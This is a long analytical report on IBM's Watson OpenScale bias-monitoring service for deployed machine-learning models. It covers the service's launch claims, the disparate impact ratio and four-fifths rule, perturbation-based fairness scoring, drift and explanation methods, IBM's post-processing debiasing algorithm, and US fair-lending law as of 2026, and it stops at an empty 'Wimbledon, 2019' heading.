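# IBM Watson OpenScale: checking deployed AI models for bias, from the 2018 launch to watsonx.governance

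## What IBM launched in 2018 and what it promised

Watson OpenScale is IBM software that checks machine-learning models while companies are using them. It logs a model's inputs and predictions, compares outcomes across groups of people, raises an alert when one group does markedly worse than another, and lists the factors behind individual decisions. IBM released the first version in September 2018 as a cloud service under a different name. IBM's examples came mostly from lending and insurance, where a model's prediction can determine whether someone gets a loan or a payout.

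A machine-learning model learns patterns from past cases instead of following rules written by a programmer, so the people who run it often can't tell why it made a given decision (hence the phrase "black box"). It can also learn a bias in those cases without anyone noticing. IBM's *AIシステムにおける透明性と信頼の構築* (2019), a technical article from the company's Japanese arm, gives the example of an American firm's hiring system that learned to favor men from ten years of applications, most of which came from men. The firm reworked the system, decided that it couldn't guarantee fairness in every case, and shut it down. Jeff Welser, who ran one of IBM's research laboratories, said in SiliconANGLE's *IBM rolls out new platform to address bias in AI decision making* (2018) that a company with very large data sets might not realize they are skewed by gender.

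Ritika Gunnar, a vice president at IBM Watson, the company's AI business, argued in MacSurfer's *IBM launches tools to detect AI fairness, bias* that firms were leaving finished models unused because they didn't trust them. IBM was selling to the companies that ran the models, not to the people the models turned down, and most of its marketing concerned those companies' risk.

### Groups, outcomes and a ratio

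A deployed model has finished training and is making predictions on real cases. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, that law or policy shields from unequal treatment. The favorable outcome is the prediction that benefits the person. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of getting a loan, getting a job and not being arrested. The monitored group is the one that may be at a disadvantage, and the reference group is the one it is compared with.

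OpenScale also accepted attributes with no legal protection, such as how long a customer has held a policy. Gunnar called bias involving such attributes "non-societal bias" and listed the length of the policy, the value of the car, age and zip code as examples. That label seems too generous for age and zip code, because age is one of IBM's own examples of a protected attribute and a zip code can stand in for race.

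The main measure of bias is the disparate impact ratio:

$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{\text{monitored group's rate of favorable outcomes}}{\text{reference group's rate of favorable outcomes}}$$

IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments*, a documentation page for a related tool that builds models automatically, gives an example from insurance. A model approves 80% of men's claims and 60% of women's. With women as the monitored group, the ratio is 60/80, or 0.75. That is below the usual limit of 0.8, which IBM takes from the "four-fifths rule" in American guidelines and case law, so the model counts as biased. Women's approval rate would have to reach 64% to meet the limit. The documentation also treats a ratio above 1.25, the inverse of 0.8, as bias against the reference group.

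Managers can grasp this ratio quickly, which is probably a large part of its appeal, but it is narrow. If a model approves 98% of men's claims and 90% of women's, the ratio is about 0.92 and triggers no alert, even though the model rejects women five times as often. The ratio also ignores whether the claims were valid. Bellamy and colleagues, all IBM researchers, cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and a proof that no model can satisfy all of them at once. They add that the field had not yet settled which measures were best. IBM's Japanese article acknowledges that OpenScale uses "fairness" in the statistical sense, not in the sense of social justice that concerns lawmakers and regulators.

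### Three announcements in three months

On 19 September IBM (2018) announced a service on its cloud that would explain a model's decisions and find faults in data and models in real time. It worked with models from Watson and from competitors' platforms, including Amazon's SageMaker and Microsoft's AzureML. The service had no real product name yet, and IBM called it "Trust and Transparency capabilities" in the English release. The phrase was also a marketing theme that autumn. IBM Watson sponsored a session called *Trust and transparency of AI for the enterprise* at a London conference on 10 October, and the speakers were an IBM chief architect and the vice president for Watson marketing (Puri and Kerner, 2018).

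Five days later IBM (2018) announced AI OpenScale, a broader platform with the same core functions plus NeuNetS, a tool that builds neural networks automatically. According to MacSurfer, IBM said NeuNetS could build networks in hours instead of weeks or months, with accuracy approaching that of an expert's design. IBM called the tool a major scientific breakthrough but planned to release it only as a beta version. NeuNetS was meant to make up for the shortage of AI engineers and had nothing to do with fairness.

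IBM made AI OpenScale generally available on 14 December 2018. The launch drew little public attention, according to TechTarget's *IBM Watson OpenScale*, which reported from IBM's February 2019 conference. By then, the product had its Watson name. Customers can now install it separately or as part of watsonx.governance, according to IBM's *Watson OpenScale*.

IBM promised much more about bias in its second announcement than in its first. In September, the service detected bias and recommended data that the people running a model could add to it to reduce the bias. In October, IBM claimed that AI OpenScale "prevents bias" through an automated "de-biasing technology", which would correct the model's predictions without retraining it.

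### The free toolkit and the paid service

Alongside the September service, IBM Research released AI Fairness 360, an open-source Python library. IBM Research's *Introducing AI Fairness 360* describes it as a summer project by a team in India and the United States. The library included more than 71 measures of bias and nine algorithms for reducing it, with tutorials on credit scoring, medical spending and classifying faces by gender. Data scientists call its functions from their own code, on training data or a model's predictions, whereas the paid service monitored a model in use and showed the results on a dashboard.

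Several reporters confused IBM's cloud service with its free toolkit. The BBC's *IBM launches tool aimed at detecting AI bias* called the service the "Fairness 360 Kit" and reported that it would be open-source. Davies (2018), in *IBM unveils software to detect AI bias*, used the same name. Feldman (2018), in *IBM Introduces Software to Alleviate AI Bias*, credited the toolkit with detecting bias at runtime, explaining decisions and recommending extra data, all of which IBM had advertised for the service. The confusion is understandable because IBM had announced both in a single release, but it misled readers about what outsiders could inspect. IBM let anyone read the toolkit's code but made no such offer for the service.

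The release also understated what other tools could do, saying that other open-source resources had "focused solely on checking for bias in training data". Two weeks later, Bellamy and colleagues wrote about the same toolkit and listed three earlier libraries: Themis-ML and Fairness Comparison, which reduce bias as well as measure it, and FairML, which audits models.

### The sales claims

IBM supported its pitch with a survey of 5,000 senior executives by its own research arm. In the English release, 82% of enterprises were considering AI, 60% feared liability issues and 63% lacked the in-house talent to manage the technology. IBM described the 60% figure differently elsewhere. In the German text in its newsroom, the same 60% feared problems with the technology's reliability, and in the October release they had "concerns over trust and compliance". A loose translation may explain the German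 wording, but not October's. Fear of liability is different from fear that the software won't work, and only the first clearly suggests a need for a bias monitor. The survey also had a sales purpose, as the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Shifting toward Enterprise-grade AI* includes a section on how IBM can help and directs readers to its AI services.

IBM described the September service as "fully automated", and the monitoring does run without supervision once somebody has set it up. But the software can't calculate a disparate impact ratio until somebody chooses an attribute, two groups, a favorable outcome and a limit, and people disagree about these choices. According to IBM's documentation, its AutoAI tool can look for protected attributes on its own, but only in English, and it will probably miss a column with unusual values.

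The claim that the service caught bias "as decisions are being made" needs a similar qualification. According to IBM's Japanese article, OpenScale stored predictions as they arrived and calculated the ratio once an hour. That is quick by audit standards, and it is hard to see how any product could have checked for bias after each decision, since a ratio between groups means nothing until there are enough decisions to compare. Still, a model could turn people down unfairly for some time before an alert appeared. The German release went further than the English one by claiming that the service avoided unbalanced results from the outset, which detection alone can't do.

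The dashboards were for business users, and Ruchir Puri, Watson's chief technology officer, told Vanian (2018), in *IBM Debuts Tools to Help Prevent Bias In Artificial Intelligence*, that this set the product apart from tools that only developers could use. The main screen listed a company's models with a percentage for accuracy and another for fairness, and highlighted in color any score below the limit. This seems convenient, and of all the claims, the product most clearly met this one. Interpreting the two scores together takes more judgement because correcting bias can lower accuracy, according to IBM's Japanese article, and a manager then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Davies doubted that transparency would help at all, since the organizations using these systems wouldn't understand what they were seeing.

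IBM was more careful in its claims about regulation. AI OpenScale logged every prediction and model version, along with the training data, which IBM said would "help" companies comply with rules such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In its Japanese article, IBM interprets the GDPR as giving people a right to learn why an AI system reached a decision about them, and adds that American credit law requires a bank to give an applicant specific reasons for a refusal. A company without records of individual decisions would struggle to meet either requirement. In *Thoughts on IBM’s Trust and Transparency Capabilities for AI*, Bowles saw the service's main value here, because it logged individual transactions throughout a model's working life and not only during testing. The log can't establish whether a given explanation would satisfy a regulator.

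In its October release, IBM also called the service "first of its kind". As a claim about checking AI for bias in general, that was wrong. Google had shown a tool for inspecting models the week before IBM's September launch, and Accenture had unveiled one over the summer. But the BBC pointed out that Google's tool didn't work in real time, so IBM could perhaps defend the phrase for a service that monitored live models from many vendors, explained them and corrected them. According to Vanian, nobody could say how the tools compared, because no outside organization had formally reviewed them.

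### IBM's principles and the problem of a faulty detector

IBM had reason to talk about trust in 2018 because Watson itself had drawn criticism. CCS Insight's *Trusting Watson* (2018), an analyst's note from launch day, reports that one investor had called Watson "a joke", that a leading cancer center had moved away from it, and that critics found it too much of a black box. The analyst thought the new tools directly addressed the black-box complaint.

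IBM presented the service as an application of principles it already held. In the English release, Beth Smith, the general manager of Watson AI, said it was "time to translate principles into practice" (the German text attributes the line to David Kenny, a senior vice president). These are probably IBM's Principles for Trust and Transparency, which Miranda (2019), in *Trust and Responsibility. Earned and Practiced Daily*, dates to May 2018. The three principles are that AI should augment human intelligence, that data and insights belong to their creator, and that new technology must be transparent and explainable. An earlier set, from January 2017, covered purpose, transparency and skills. In TechRepublic's *3 guiding principles for ethical AI, from IBM CEO Ginni Rometty*, Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, explained the transparency principle as a duty for companies to be clear about how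 they train their AI and on what data. The 2017 set, as published in IBM's *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era*, doesn't mention bias.

OpenScale put the third of the 2018 principles into practice but had little to do with the other two. IBM's Japanese article instead links OpenScale to a separate IBM ethics guide and says it implements two of the guide's five areas, explainability and fairness.

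In its 2018 principles, IBM also promised to keep testing its own systems for bias. Vanian recalls that researchers, including Joy Buolamwini of MIT, had recently found that face recognition from IBM and Microsoft was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Both companies said they had since reduced their error rates. It isn't clear that the new service would have caught the problem, because the researchers had found a gap in accuracy, while the disparate impact ratio compares how often each group gets the good outcome. A model can score well on that ratio while making many more mistakes about one group than the other.

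Davies raised the broadest objection on the day of the launch, asking why anyone should trust an algorithm to find hidden faults in other algorithms when it might be biased too and could make matters worse. This worry seems overstated for the ratio, which is a division that anyone with the log can check by hand. It applies more to the parts of the product that explain predictions and correct them, because those rely on their own algorithms, which can fail in ways a customer wouldn't easily see.

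IBM's materials only partly answer Davies. In its 2018 principles, IBM conceded that "bias can never be fully eliminated", which is in tension with its October release about software that prevents bias. Aleksandra Mojsilović of IBM Research told New Atlas that even people find fairness hard to define, and that IBM had opened its toolkit so that others could contribute. Outside scrutiny is a reasonable answer to Davies, but IBM gave that answer about its free library, AI Fairness 360, not about the service it was selling.

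## How OpenScale monitored a loan model: bias, drift and explanations

IBM demonstrated OpenScale with a credit-risk model that labels each loan applicant "Risk" or "No Risk". The training data holds 20 attributes for each applicant, including sex and age. In digidevcon's lab instructions, *Fairness and Drift*, the user configures each monitor by hand. In D'Angelo and Sturdevant's tutorial, *Getting started with IBM Watson OpenScale (automated setup)*, an installer does most of the setup. The lab sends the model 200 random requests, and the installer inserts historical data to simulate a model that has been in use for some time. Because neither involves real lending, the results show how the software works but not how often banks' models are biased.

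### From logged requests to an alert

OpenScale can't measure anything without the payload, which is the data that the model scores. IBM describes payload logging as saving all of this data to a database. In the lab, this happens automatically because the model runs on IBM's own Watson Machine Learning service.

The user then drags "No Risk" into the box for favorable outcomes and "Risk" into the box for unfavorable ones. OpenScale analyzes the training data and recommends checking sex and age for bias. IBM added these recommendations after launch; before that, users had to choose attributes from their own knowledge of the model. The lab compares women with men, and applicants aged 18–25 with those aged 26–75. The user sets the alert threshold to 95% for both attributes and the minimum number of records to 200. According to IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations in Watson OpenScale*, the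 software computes only the disparate impact ratio unless the user asks for other measures.

In the lab's example, 73% of the results for women are favorable, compared with 78% for men. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives a fairness score of 93.6%, which is below the lab's threshold, so OpenScale raises an alert. With a threshold of 80%, it would raise one only if the women's rate fell below 62.4%.

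The bias threshold applies to the ratio between two groups' rates of favorable outcomes, but IBM's documentation is muddled about this. In its example, the monitor detects bias because one group has 70% favorable outcomes and the threshold is 80%. If the other group's rate is also 70%, however, the score is 100% and the monitor should detect no bias.

IBM says the minimum number of records is meant to keep small samples from skewing the result. For a threshold as strict as 95%, 200 records seems too few. Suppose a model approves 75% of both sexes in the long run, and 100 women and 100 men apply. By chance alone, the women's approval rate would fall below 95% of the men's in roughly one check out of four, but almost never below 80%.

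### Where the 80% limit comes from

The 80% convention comes from American hiring guidelines dating from 1978. According to the official text from the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies will generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap may still count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. The guidelines don't cover age discrimination, so even an employer couldn't apply them to the demonstration's comparison of younger and older people.

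Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that computer scientists have mistaken this rule for a whole body of law. To establish disparate impact in court, a plaintiff needs a suitable comparison population, an appropriate statistical test and a causal link between the practice and the outcome. The defendant can then argue that the practice is a business necessity. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish disparate impact. A bank that finds a less discriminatory model while preparing its defense must use it, whatever the ratio.

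In the later version of the paper, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to California guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, but they quote an account of a drafting meeting where it was a compromise between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%. The drafters also needed a check that officials could do without statistical training. Federal agencies later used the rule to decide which cases deserved attention, when the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. Watkins and Chen add that a federal court has since refused to accept compliance with the rule as a sufficient defense. American fair-lending regulations don't mention the rule in connection with disparate impact.

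IBM helped to spread the 80% convention. Watkins and Chen list AI Fairness 360 among the toolkits that suggest it. They also cite a data scientist who found no threshold in a Microsoft toolkit, then looked in IBM's and adopted its 80%. IBM's *Fairness evaluations*, updated in October 2024, still gives 0.8 as the lower bound for a measure called the impact score. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) calls the rule a crude test that flags some practices needlessly and misses others.

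These criticisms are convincing when someone treats a score above 80% as proof of fairness, but weaker when a score below 80% only prompts a closer look, which is roughly how the agencies used the rule. OpenScale also lets the customer choose another threshold, though a bank that chooses 80% for a loan model should know that the figure is a rule of thumb from hiring.

Even in hiring, the rule may not last much longer. The EEOC has asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. In lending, federal enforcement has already declined. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade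 Commission had joined other agencies in dropping disparate-impact claims. In October two organizations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in its fair-lending rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

### Scoring every applicant twice

The lab's favorable-outcome rates, 73% for women and 78% for men, come from the dashboard's default view, "Payload + Perturbed", which mixes real applicants with altered copies of them. They are therefore not the rates for the real applicants alone.

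According to IBM's *Calculating fairness*, OpenScale copies each woman's record, changes the sex to male, leaves every other input alone and sends the copy to the model. It adds the results to those of the real men. It also copies each man's record as a woman's and adds those results to the real women's. The score then compares the two enlarged groups.

In an invented example, a bank's model approves 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men. When OpenScale switches each applicant's recorded sex and rescores them, the model approves 62 of the women and 78 of the men.

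| | Scored as women | Scored as men |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 women | 60 approved | 62 approved |
| The 100 men | 78 approved | 80 approved |
| All 200 people | 138 approved (69%) | 142 approved (71%) |

The raw ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, which would trigger an alert at the 80% threshold. The combined ratio is much higher:

$$\frac{(60+78)/200}{(80+62)/200} = \frac{69\%}{71\%} \approx 0.97$$

This wouldn't trigger an alert even at 95%, because both sides of the combined ratio now contain the same 200 people and differ only in the sex on the form. The women still do much worse than the men. Even if the bank scored everybody as a man, 62% of the women and 80% of the men would pass. This 18-point gap comes from other inputs that differ between the two groups, such as income or employment history.

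The combined ratio therefore measures how far the model uses sex directly. Because the same people appear on both sides of the ratio, a chance difference between the women and men who happened to apply can't cause a false alarm. But the ratio can miss a large gap that arises through other inputs. IBM named the ratio after disparate impact, which in law concerns neutral-looking practices with unequal results, so the combined ratio is a poor measure of it.

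The combined score also needs a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule's 80%, and the lab's 95% makes more sense. If the lab's percentages cover all 200 requests, changing only the applicants' sex from male to female moved a net ten people from "No Risk" to "Risk". A lender would probably struggle to defend that, although the score of 93.6% looks respectable. A model that would approve 80% of all applicants if they were men and 65% of the same people if they were women would score 81%, so it would pass at the 80% threshold despite the 15-point gap.

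IBM's documentation isn't consistent about which figure triggers the alert. According to *Calculating fairness*, the algorithm uses the latest payload records and the model's behavior on the perturbed data to decide whether a model is biased. This suggests that the combined figure triggers the alert, which fits the lab's default view. However, IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* gives a ratio computed from payload data and doesn't mention altered copies. The combined figure probably triggered the lab's alert, but other versions may work differently. D'Angelo and Sturdevant mention a "view calculation" link that shows how the software calculated a score, and in the lab a "Payload" button shows the data that the model received. For the invented bank, that button would be the quickest way to see the gap between 60% and 80%.

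### When sex is not an input

Many lenders would leave sex out of the model. Perturbation then finds no bias, because changing an input the model never receives can't change its prediction. The model can still treat women worse if its other inputs are correlated with sex. IBM's *Indirect bias* gives purchase history as an example of an input that can reveal a person's sex.

To look for indirect bias, the bank keeps sex as a "meta field", a column that it logs with each request but doesn't use to train the model. The training data needs the same column. OpenScale searches for correlations between sex and the model's real inputs, and uses the correlated inputs as proxies for sex. This requires more than 4,000 records, 20 times the lab's minimum for an ordinary fairness check. The dashboard lists the most relevant proxies and the strength of each correlation, according to IBM's *Viewing fairness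 results for indirect bias*. It also shows the most frequent values and the number of favorable outcomes for each group.

This can help a bank start investigating, but a correlation doesn't show that an input causes the gap. Several inputs together might also reveal an applicant's sex even if none does alone. If an input such as income is correlated with sex but also predicts repayment, someone at the bank has to decide whether to keep using it.

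IBM describes this analysis for fields that the bank has excluded from training. The demonstration model uses sex as an input, so OpenScale applies the perturbation check instead, which misses gaps that arise through proxies. A bank that removed sex from its model could therefore get better information about proxies than one that left it in.

### Drift

A bank also needs to know whether its model still works as its applicants change. The bank can test this directly by comparing predictions with what borrowers went on to do, but a loan can take years to go bad. OpenScale's drift monitor estimates how well the model is working before those outcomes are known.

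OpenScale trains an internal model on the loan model's training data, where the right answers are known, to recognize the kinds of case that the loan model gets wrong. It then applies this internal model to new requests. If more of them resemble the loan model's past mistakes, OpenScale estimates that accuracy has dropped. A separate check estimates how many requests are inconsistent with the training data, whether or not the loan model is likely to get them wrong. For example, an applicant with an unusual combination of age and loan size might count as inconsistent.

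The lab sets the alert at a 10% drop in accuracy and requires at least 100 records. In its example, the estimated drop is 2% but 12% of requests are inconsistent with the training data, which shows that the two checks can give quite different readings. The lab generated its requests at random, so the 12% can't be evidence that a real population of borrowers had changed.

The accuracy figure is reliable only if the model keeps making the same kinds of mistake. In a recession, people who would once have repaid their loans may start to default, even though their applications look the same as before. Neither check would detect this, because the inputs have not changed. The bank would find out only when it could compare the model's predictions with actual repayment records.

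The lab's drift monitor handled only structured data, such as the named fields in a loan application. In *DetAIL*, Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues (2022) extended drift detection to text and integrated it into OpenScale. Their preferred method turns each sentence into a list of numbers and trains a neural network to reconstruct the lists from the training data. A sentence that the network reconstructs badly counts as drifted. When trained on reviews of insurance companies, the network distinguished them from news articles with about 95% accuracy, but from restaurant reviews with only about 82%. These are fairly easy tests, since a company's customers are more likely to change their wording gradually than to switch to an unrelated subject.

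### Explaining one decision

OpenScale offers two kinds of explanation for a single case, such as the refusal of a particular applicant, which a ratio between groups can't explain.

One kind of explanation gives each input a weight showing how much it pushed the prediction towards "Risk" or "No Risk". According to IBM Developer, the software sends the model many slightly altered versions of the application and builds its own model of which inputs contributed to the result. This closely resembles LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to a complicated model's predictions for cases similar to the one being explained.

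The other kind identifies the smallest set of changes that would produce a different prediction. In the lab's version, the software moves each value towards its median in the training data until the prediction flips. It also reports the largest changes that would leave the prediction unchanged. D'Angelo and Sturdevant show an applicant whom the model had labeled "Risk". Adding a guarantor was enough to change the label to "No Risk", which the user could confirm by changing only that field and scoring the application again.

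Unlike a list of weights, an explanation like that gives the applicant something to act on. But it identifies one change that would have reversed the refusal, not the reason for it. D'Angelo and Sturdevant tell the reader to pick a woman whose record is marked "Group Bias", but they don't report whether changing her sex would also have reversed the decision. If it would have, the guarantor explanation would still be true, but a loan officer who read only that would miss the discrimination. The software also moves values only towards the median, so it could overlook a smaller change in the other direction.

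The weights describe a simplified copy of the loan model for cases similar to one applicant's, and the copy may fit badly if the real model's behavior changes abruptly among those cases. If the software picks its variations at random, two runs on the same applicant can give somewhat different weights. Some variations will describe people who couldn't exist, such as a 19-year-old with 20 years in the same job, and the model's outputs for them are little guide to real decisions. A lender that wanted to mislead an auditor could in principle build a model that detected these artificial requests and responded to them differently.

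D'Angelo and Sturdevant warn that an explanation of either kind takes thousands of calls to the model, and that a search for the smallest change can run for a few minutes. The fairness check needs only about one extra call per applicant. A bank that refused 1,000 people a day would need millions of calls to explain every refusal, so it would probably reserve explanations for applicants who complained or cases an auditor picked out.

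## How OpenScale corrected biased decisions: IBM's experiment and Wimbledon

An alert about bias doesn't help an applicant whom the model has just rejected. In October 2018 IBM promised that its software would also correct biased predictions. *Debiasing options*, a page of IBM's product documentation, describes two ways OpenScale did this.

IBM calls the first passive debiasing. Every hour, OpenScale picks out the requests from the past hour where it expects the model to be biased. It changes the protected attribute in each record from the minority value to the majority value, sends the altered record to the model, and treats the new prediction as the corrected one. It then recalculates the fairness score and displays it under a tab called "Debiased model". The tab shows a manager what fairer output would have looked like, but it doesn't change any loan decisions, and by then the bank may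 already have acted on the original predictions.

Active debiasing changes the bank's decisions. The bank's developers point their loan software at a different address, the debiased endpoint, which runs the bank's model and checks whether the prediction is likely to be biased. If so, the endpoint alters the protected attribute, runs the model again and returns the second prediction. Otherwise, it returns the first. IBM supplies code for this in three forms, so switching shouldn't take much work, but the bank has to choose to do it. If the software keeps using the old address, the bank will see charts of fairer decisions, but its actual decisions won't change.

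In active debiasing, OpenScale alters the input to the model and returns the model's output. The model itself doesn't change, so IBM's description of this as "changing the model in real time" is misleading.

### The algorithm

The documentation closely matches a method that IBM researchers published in December 2018. One of its authors, Manish Bhide, was OpenScale's chief architect, according to IBM's *Manish Bhide*, a staff profile, and another was Ruchir Puri, Watson's chief technology officer. Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2018), in *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, start from a finished model whose inner workings they can't see. With women as the disadvantaged group in a loan model, the method works like this:

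1. Take a set of women's applications and score each one twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's. The score is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the applicant deserves the favorable outcome. The difference is the woman's individual bias score:

$$b = \text{score as a man} - \text{score as a woman}$$

2. Mark the women with the largest differences. Set the cut-off so that correcting the marked women brings the disparate impact ratio for all the applicants in the set, men included, to an acceptable level, such as 0.8.
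3. Train a second, smaller model to recognize the marked women from their other inputs. This is the detector.
4. When a new woman applies, run the detector on her application. If it flags her, give her the prediction she would have had as a man. Leave every other prediction alone, including all of the men's.

Suppose the model approves anyone who scores above 0.5, and a woman scores 0.45 but would score 0.56 as a man. If the detector flags her, her refusal becomes an approval. Another woman might score 0.20 but would score 0.31 as a man. The detector could flag her too, but she would still be refused.

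The bank could do without the detector by scoring every woman twice, as Lohia and colleagues concede for an attribute with two values. They defend the detector mainly on cost. An attribute such as race has many values, each of which takes another call to the model, and they expected customers to pay for every call. With the detector, only flagged applicants need a second call. They also argue that the cut-off prevents overcompensation by limiting the correction to the worst cases. That is a good reason to have a cut-off, but the bank could apply the same one to scores it had calculated directly.

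The saving seems smaller in OpenScale than in the paper, because the product's fairness check already rescored applicants with the attribute changed. The detector also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags a woman whose sex made no difference, her prediction stays the same. The more serious mistake is missing a woman whom the model refused because of her sex, since the endpoint then returns the refusal as a debiased prediction.

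The method doesn't require data on who was actually a good risk, because it only compares the model's predictions with one another. This is an advantage in lending, where true outcomes arrive late, or never for people who were refused. But the method also doesn't show whether a changed decision was a good one, and some of the newly approved women may default.

### IBM's experiment

Lohia and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. One has census records for 45,222 Americans, and the model predicts who earns more than $50,000. Another covers 1,000 German credit applicants. The third covers 6,167 criminal defendants from the COMPAS data published by the news organization ProPublica, and the favorable prediction is that a defendant won't reoffend. Each dataset has two protected attributes (sex and age in the German data, sex and race in the others), which gives six problems. For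 each problem, they split the data at random 25 times, using 60% to train the model, 20% to tune the correction and 20% to test it.

The researchers first checked the detector against the answers they got by scoring everyone twice. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people it should flag and on people it shouldn't, was above 0.85 on all six problems when the underlying model was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs. With random forests, which combine many decision trees, the lowest figure was about 0.80. That is good enough to be useful, but at 0.80 the detector could be missing one in five of the people it should flag.

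They then compared the whole method with two other methods from IBM's AI Fairness 360 library. In borderline cases, where the model's score is close to 0.5, reject option classification gives the favorable outcome to everyone in the disadvantaged group and the unfavorable one to everyone in the other group. Equalized odds post-processing changes randomly chosen predictions to try to give both groups the same error rates.

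IBM's method stayed closest to the original model's accuracy. It reduced individual bias the most on the German and COMPAS data and never made it worse, whereas both rivals sometimes did. But reject option classification did better on disparate impact in five of the six problems. Lohia and colleagues claim superior performance on the "combination" of accuracy and the two kinds of fairness, which is reasonable for a user who cares about all three. A bank that mainly wanted a disparate impact ratio above 0.8 would have had good reason to choose reject option classification.

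The researchers suggest that the rival did well because it wasn't also designed to reduce individual bias. A more specific explanation is that it can change more kinds of decisions. In an ordinary logistic regression, changing the recorded sex shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, which moves the score most when it is near 0.5. The women with the largest individual bias scores are therefore mostly borderline cases, so the two methods begin with similar people. But the rival can also approve a woman whom the model would have refused even as a man, and it refuses some men. IBM's method does neither, so it runs out of decisions to change much sooner. This probably also explains why IBM's method lost so little accuracy.

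### What the correction leaves in place

The invented bank from the discussion of perturbation shows how soon that can happen. Its model approves 60 of 100 women and 80 of 100 men, and would approve 62 of the women if it scored them as men. Assume that no woman would lose by the change. Even a perfect detector could then find only two women to help:

$$\frac{62}{80} = 0.775$$

The ratio was 0.75 before the correction and is still below 0.8 afterwards. To reach 0.8, the bank would have to approve 64 women, two more than any cut-off in the algorithm's second step can produce. The rest of the gap comes from other inputs, which the method does not change. If the bank had left sex out of the model, every individual bias score would be zero and the detector would have nothing to learn.

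Lohia (2021), in *Priority-based Post-processing Bias Mitigation for Individual and Group Fairness*, revised the method without removing this limit. The newer version drops the detector, scores a whole batch of cases under both values of the attribute, and corrects the largest differences first until the ratio reaches 0.9. On a set of criminal sentencing records, where men were the disadvantaged group, it changed 784 predictions, compared with 1,163 for the 2018 method. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because Lohia describes the older method as picking cases at random, whereas the 2018 paper corrects only the cases with the highest scores. The newer version also needs a full batch, so it couldn't handle applicants one at a time as the endpoint does. It still corrects only people whose prediction depends on the attribute, so it raises the ratio to 0.9 only "if achievable" within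 that group.

Lohia correctly argues that removing sex from a model isn't enough, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. But that is a poor argument for this remedy, which works only by changing the sex attribute.

IBM promised correction without retraining, but under "Next steps" it tells users that to mitigate bias they "must build a new version of the model". OpenScale stores the biased records in a table, people label them by hand, and the customer retrains the model with the new labels added. Retraining could address some of the gaps that the endpoint can't, depending on which records end up in the table and how people label them. Nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so whoever labels the record has to decide what the right answer should have been.

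### Whether a lender may use it

The endpoint uses an applicant's sex and sometimes changes the decision because of it. Since 1974, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has prohibited American creditors from discriminating by sex "with respect to any aspect of a credit transaction", so a bank would need legal advice before switching the endpoint on.

The endpoint is easier to defend than it first appears, because it gives a flagged woman the same prediction that the model gives a man with the same application. This removes a difference in treatment. Reject option classification introduces one by approving a borderline woman and rejecting a borderline man with an identical application, which would be very hard to defend. Still, IBM's method isn't even-handed. It runs the detector only on the disadvantaged group, so it never checks whether a rejected man would have been approved as a woman.

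The bank's more serious problem is the underlying model. If a prediction changes when only the applicant's sex changes, the model is treating people differently by sex. The simplest fix is to remove that input and retrain, which would leave the endpoint with nothing to correct. In American lending, the endpoint is therefore mainly a way to patch a model that the bank probably shouldn't be running. The passive calculation also creates a risk, since it gives the bank an hourly record of people whom the model may have refused because of their sex. A bank that kept this record and did nothing would find it harder to defend itself in court.

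Until 2026, federal rules also gave lenders a reason to worry about gaps that arise through neutral inputs. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognized disparate-impact claims under an "effects test". The wording dated from 1977 and had hardly changed since, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026. In its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the agency argues that the Act's text contains no language about effects, and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The older regulation had relied on reports in which Congress told courts they could consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

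The rule also narrows an exception that might have allowed bias corrections. Lenders can run special purpose credit programs for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit, and the old rule let these programs consider characteristics such as sex. But a commercial lender needed a written plan identifying the people the program was meant to benefit, so a silent correction inside an ordinary loan application would probably not have qualified. The new rule prohibits or restricts programs that target customers by characteristics such as race or sex, according to the law firm Steptoe.

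According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), the changes take effect on 21 July 2026, and it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency's reading. Two organizations filed a lawsuit against the rule in October in the federal court in Massachusetts, the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Mortgage lenders also have to consider the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims.

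As of late 2026, most lenders have less reason under federal credit rules to close a gap between groups, but they are still banned from treating applicants differently by sex. Changing individual decisions based on sex is therefore harder to justify than it was when IBM launched the feature. Monitoring the model or retraining it without sex as an input is safer.

### Wimbledon, 2019

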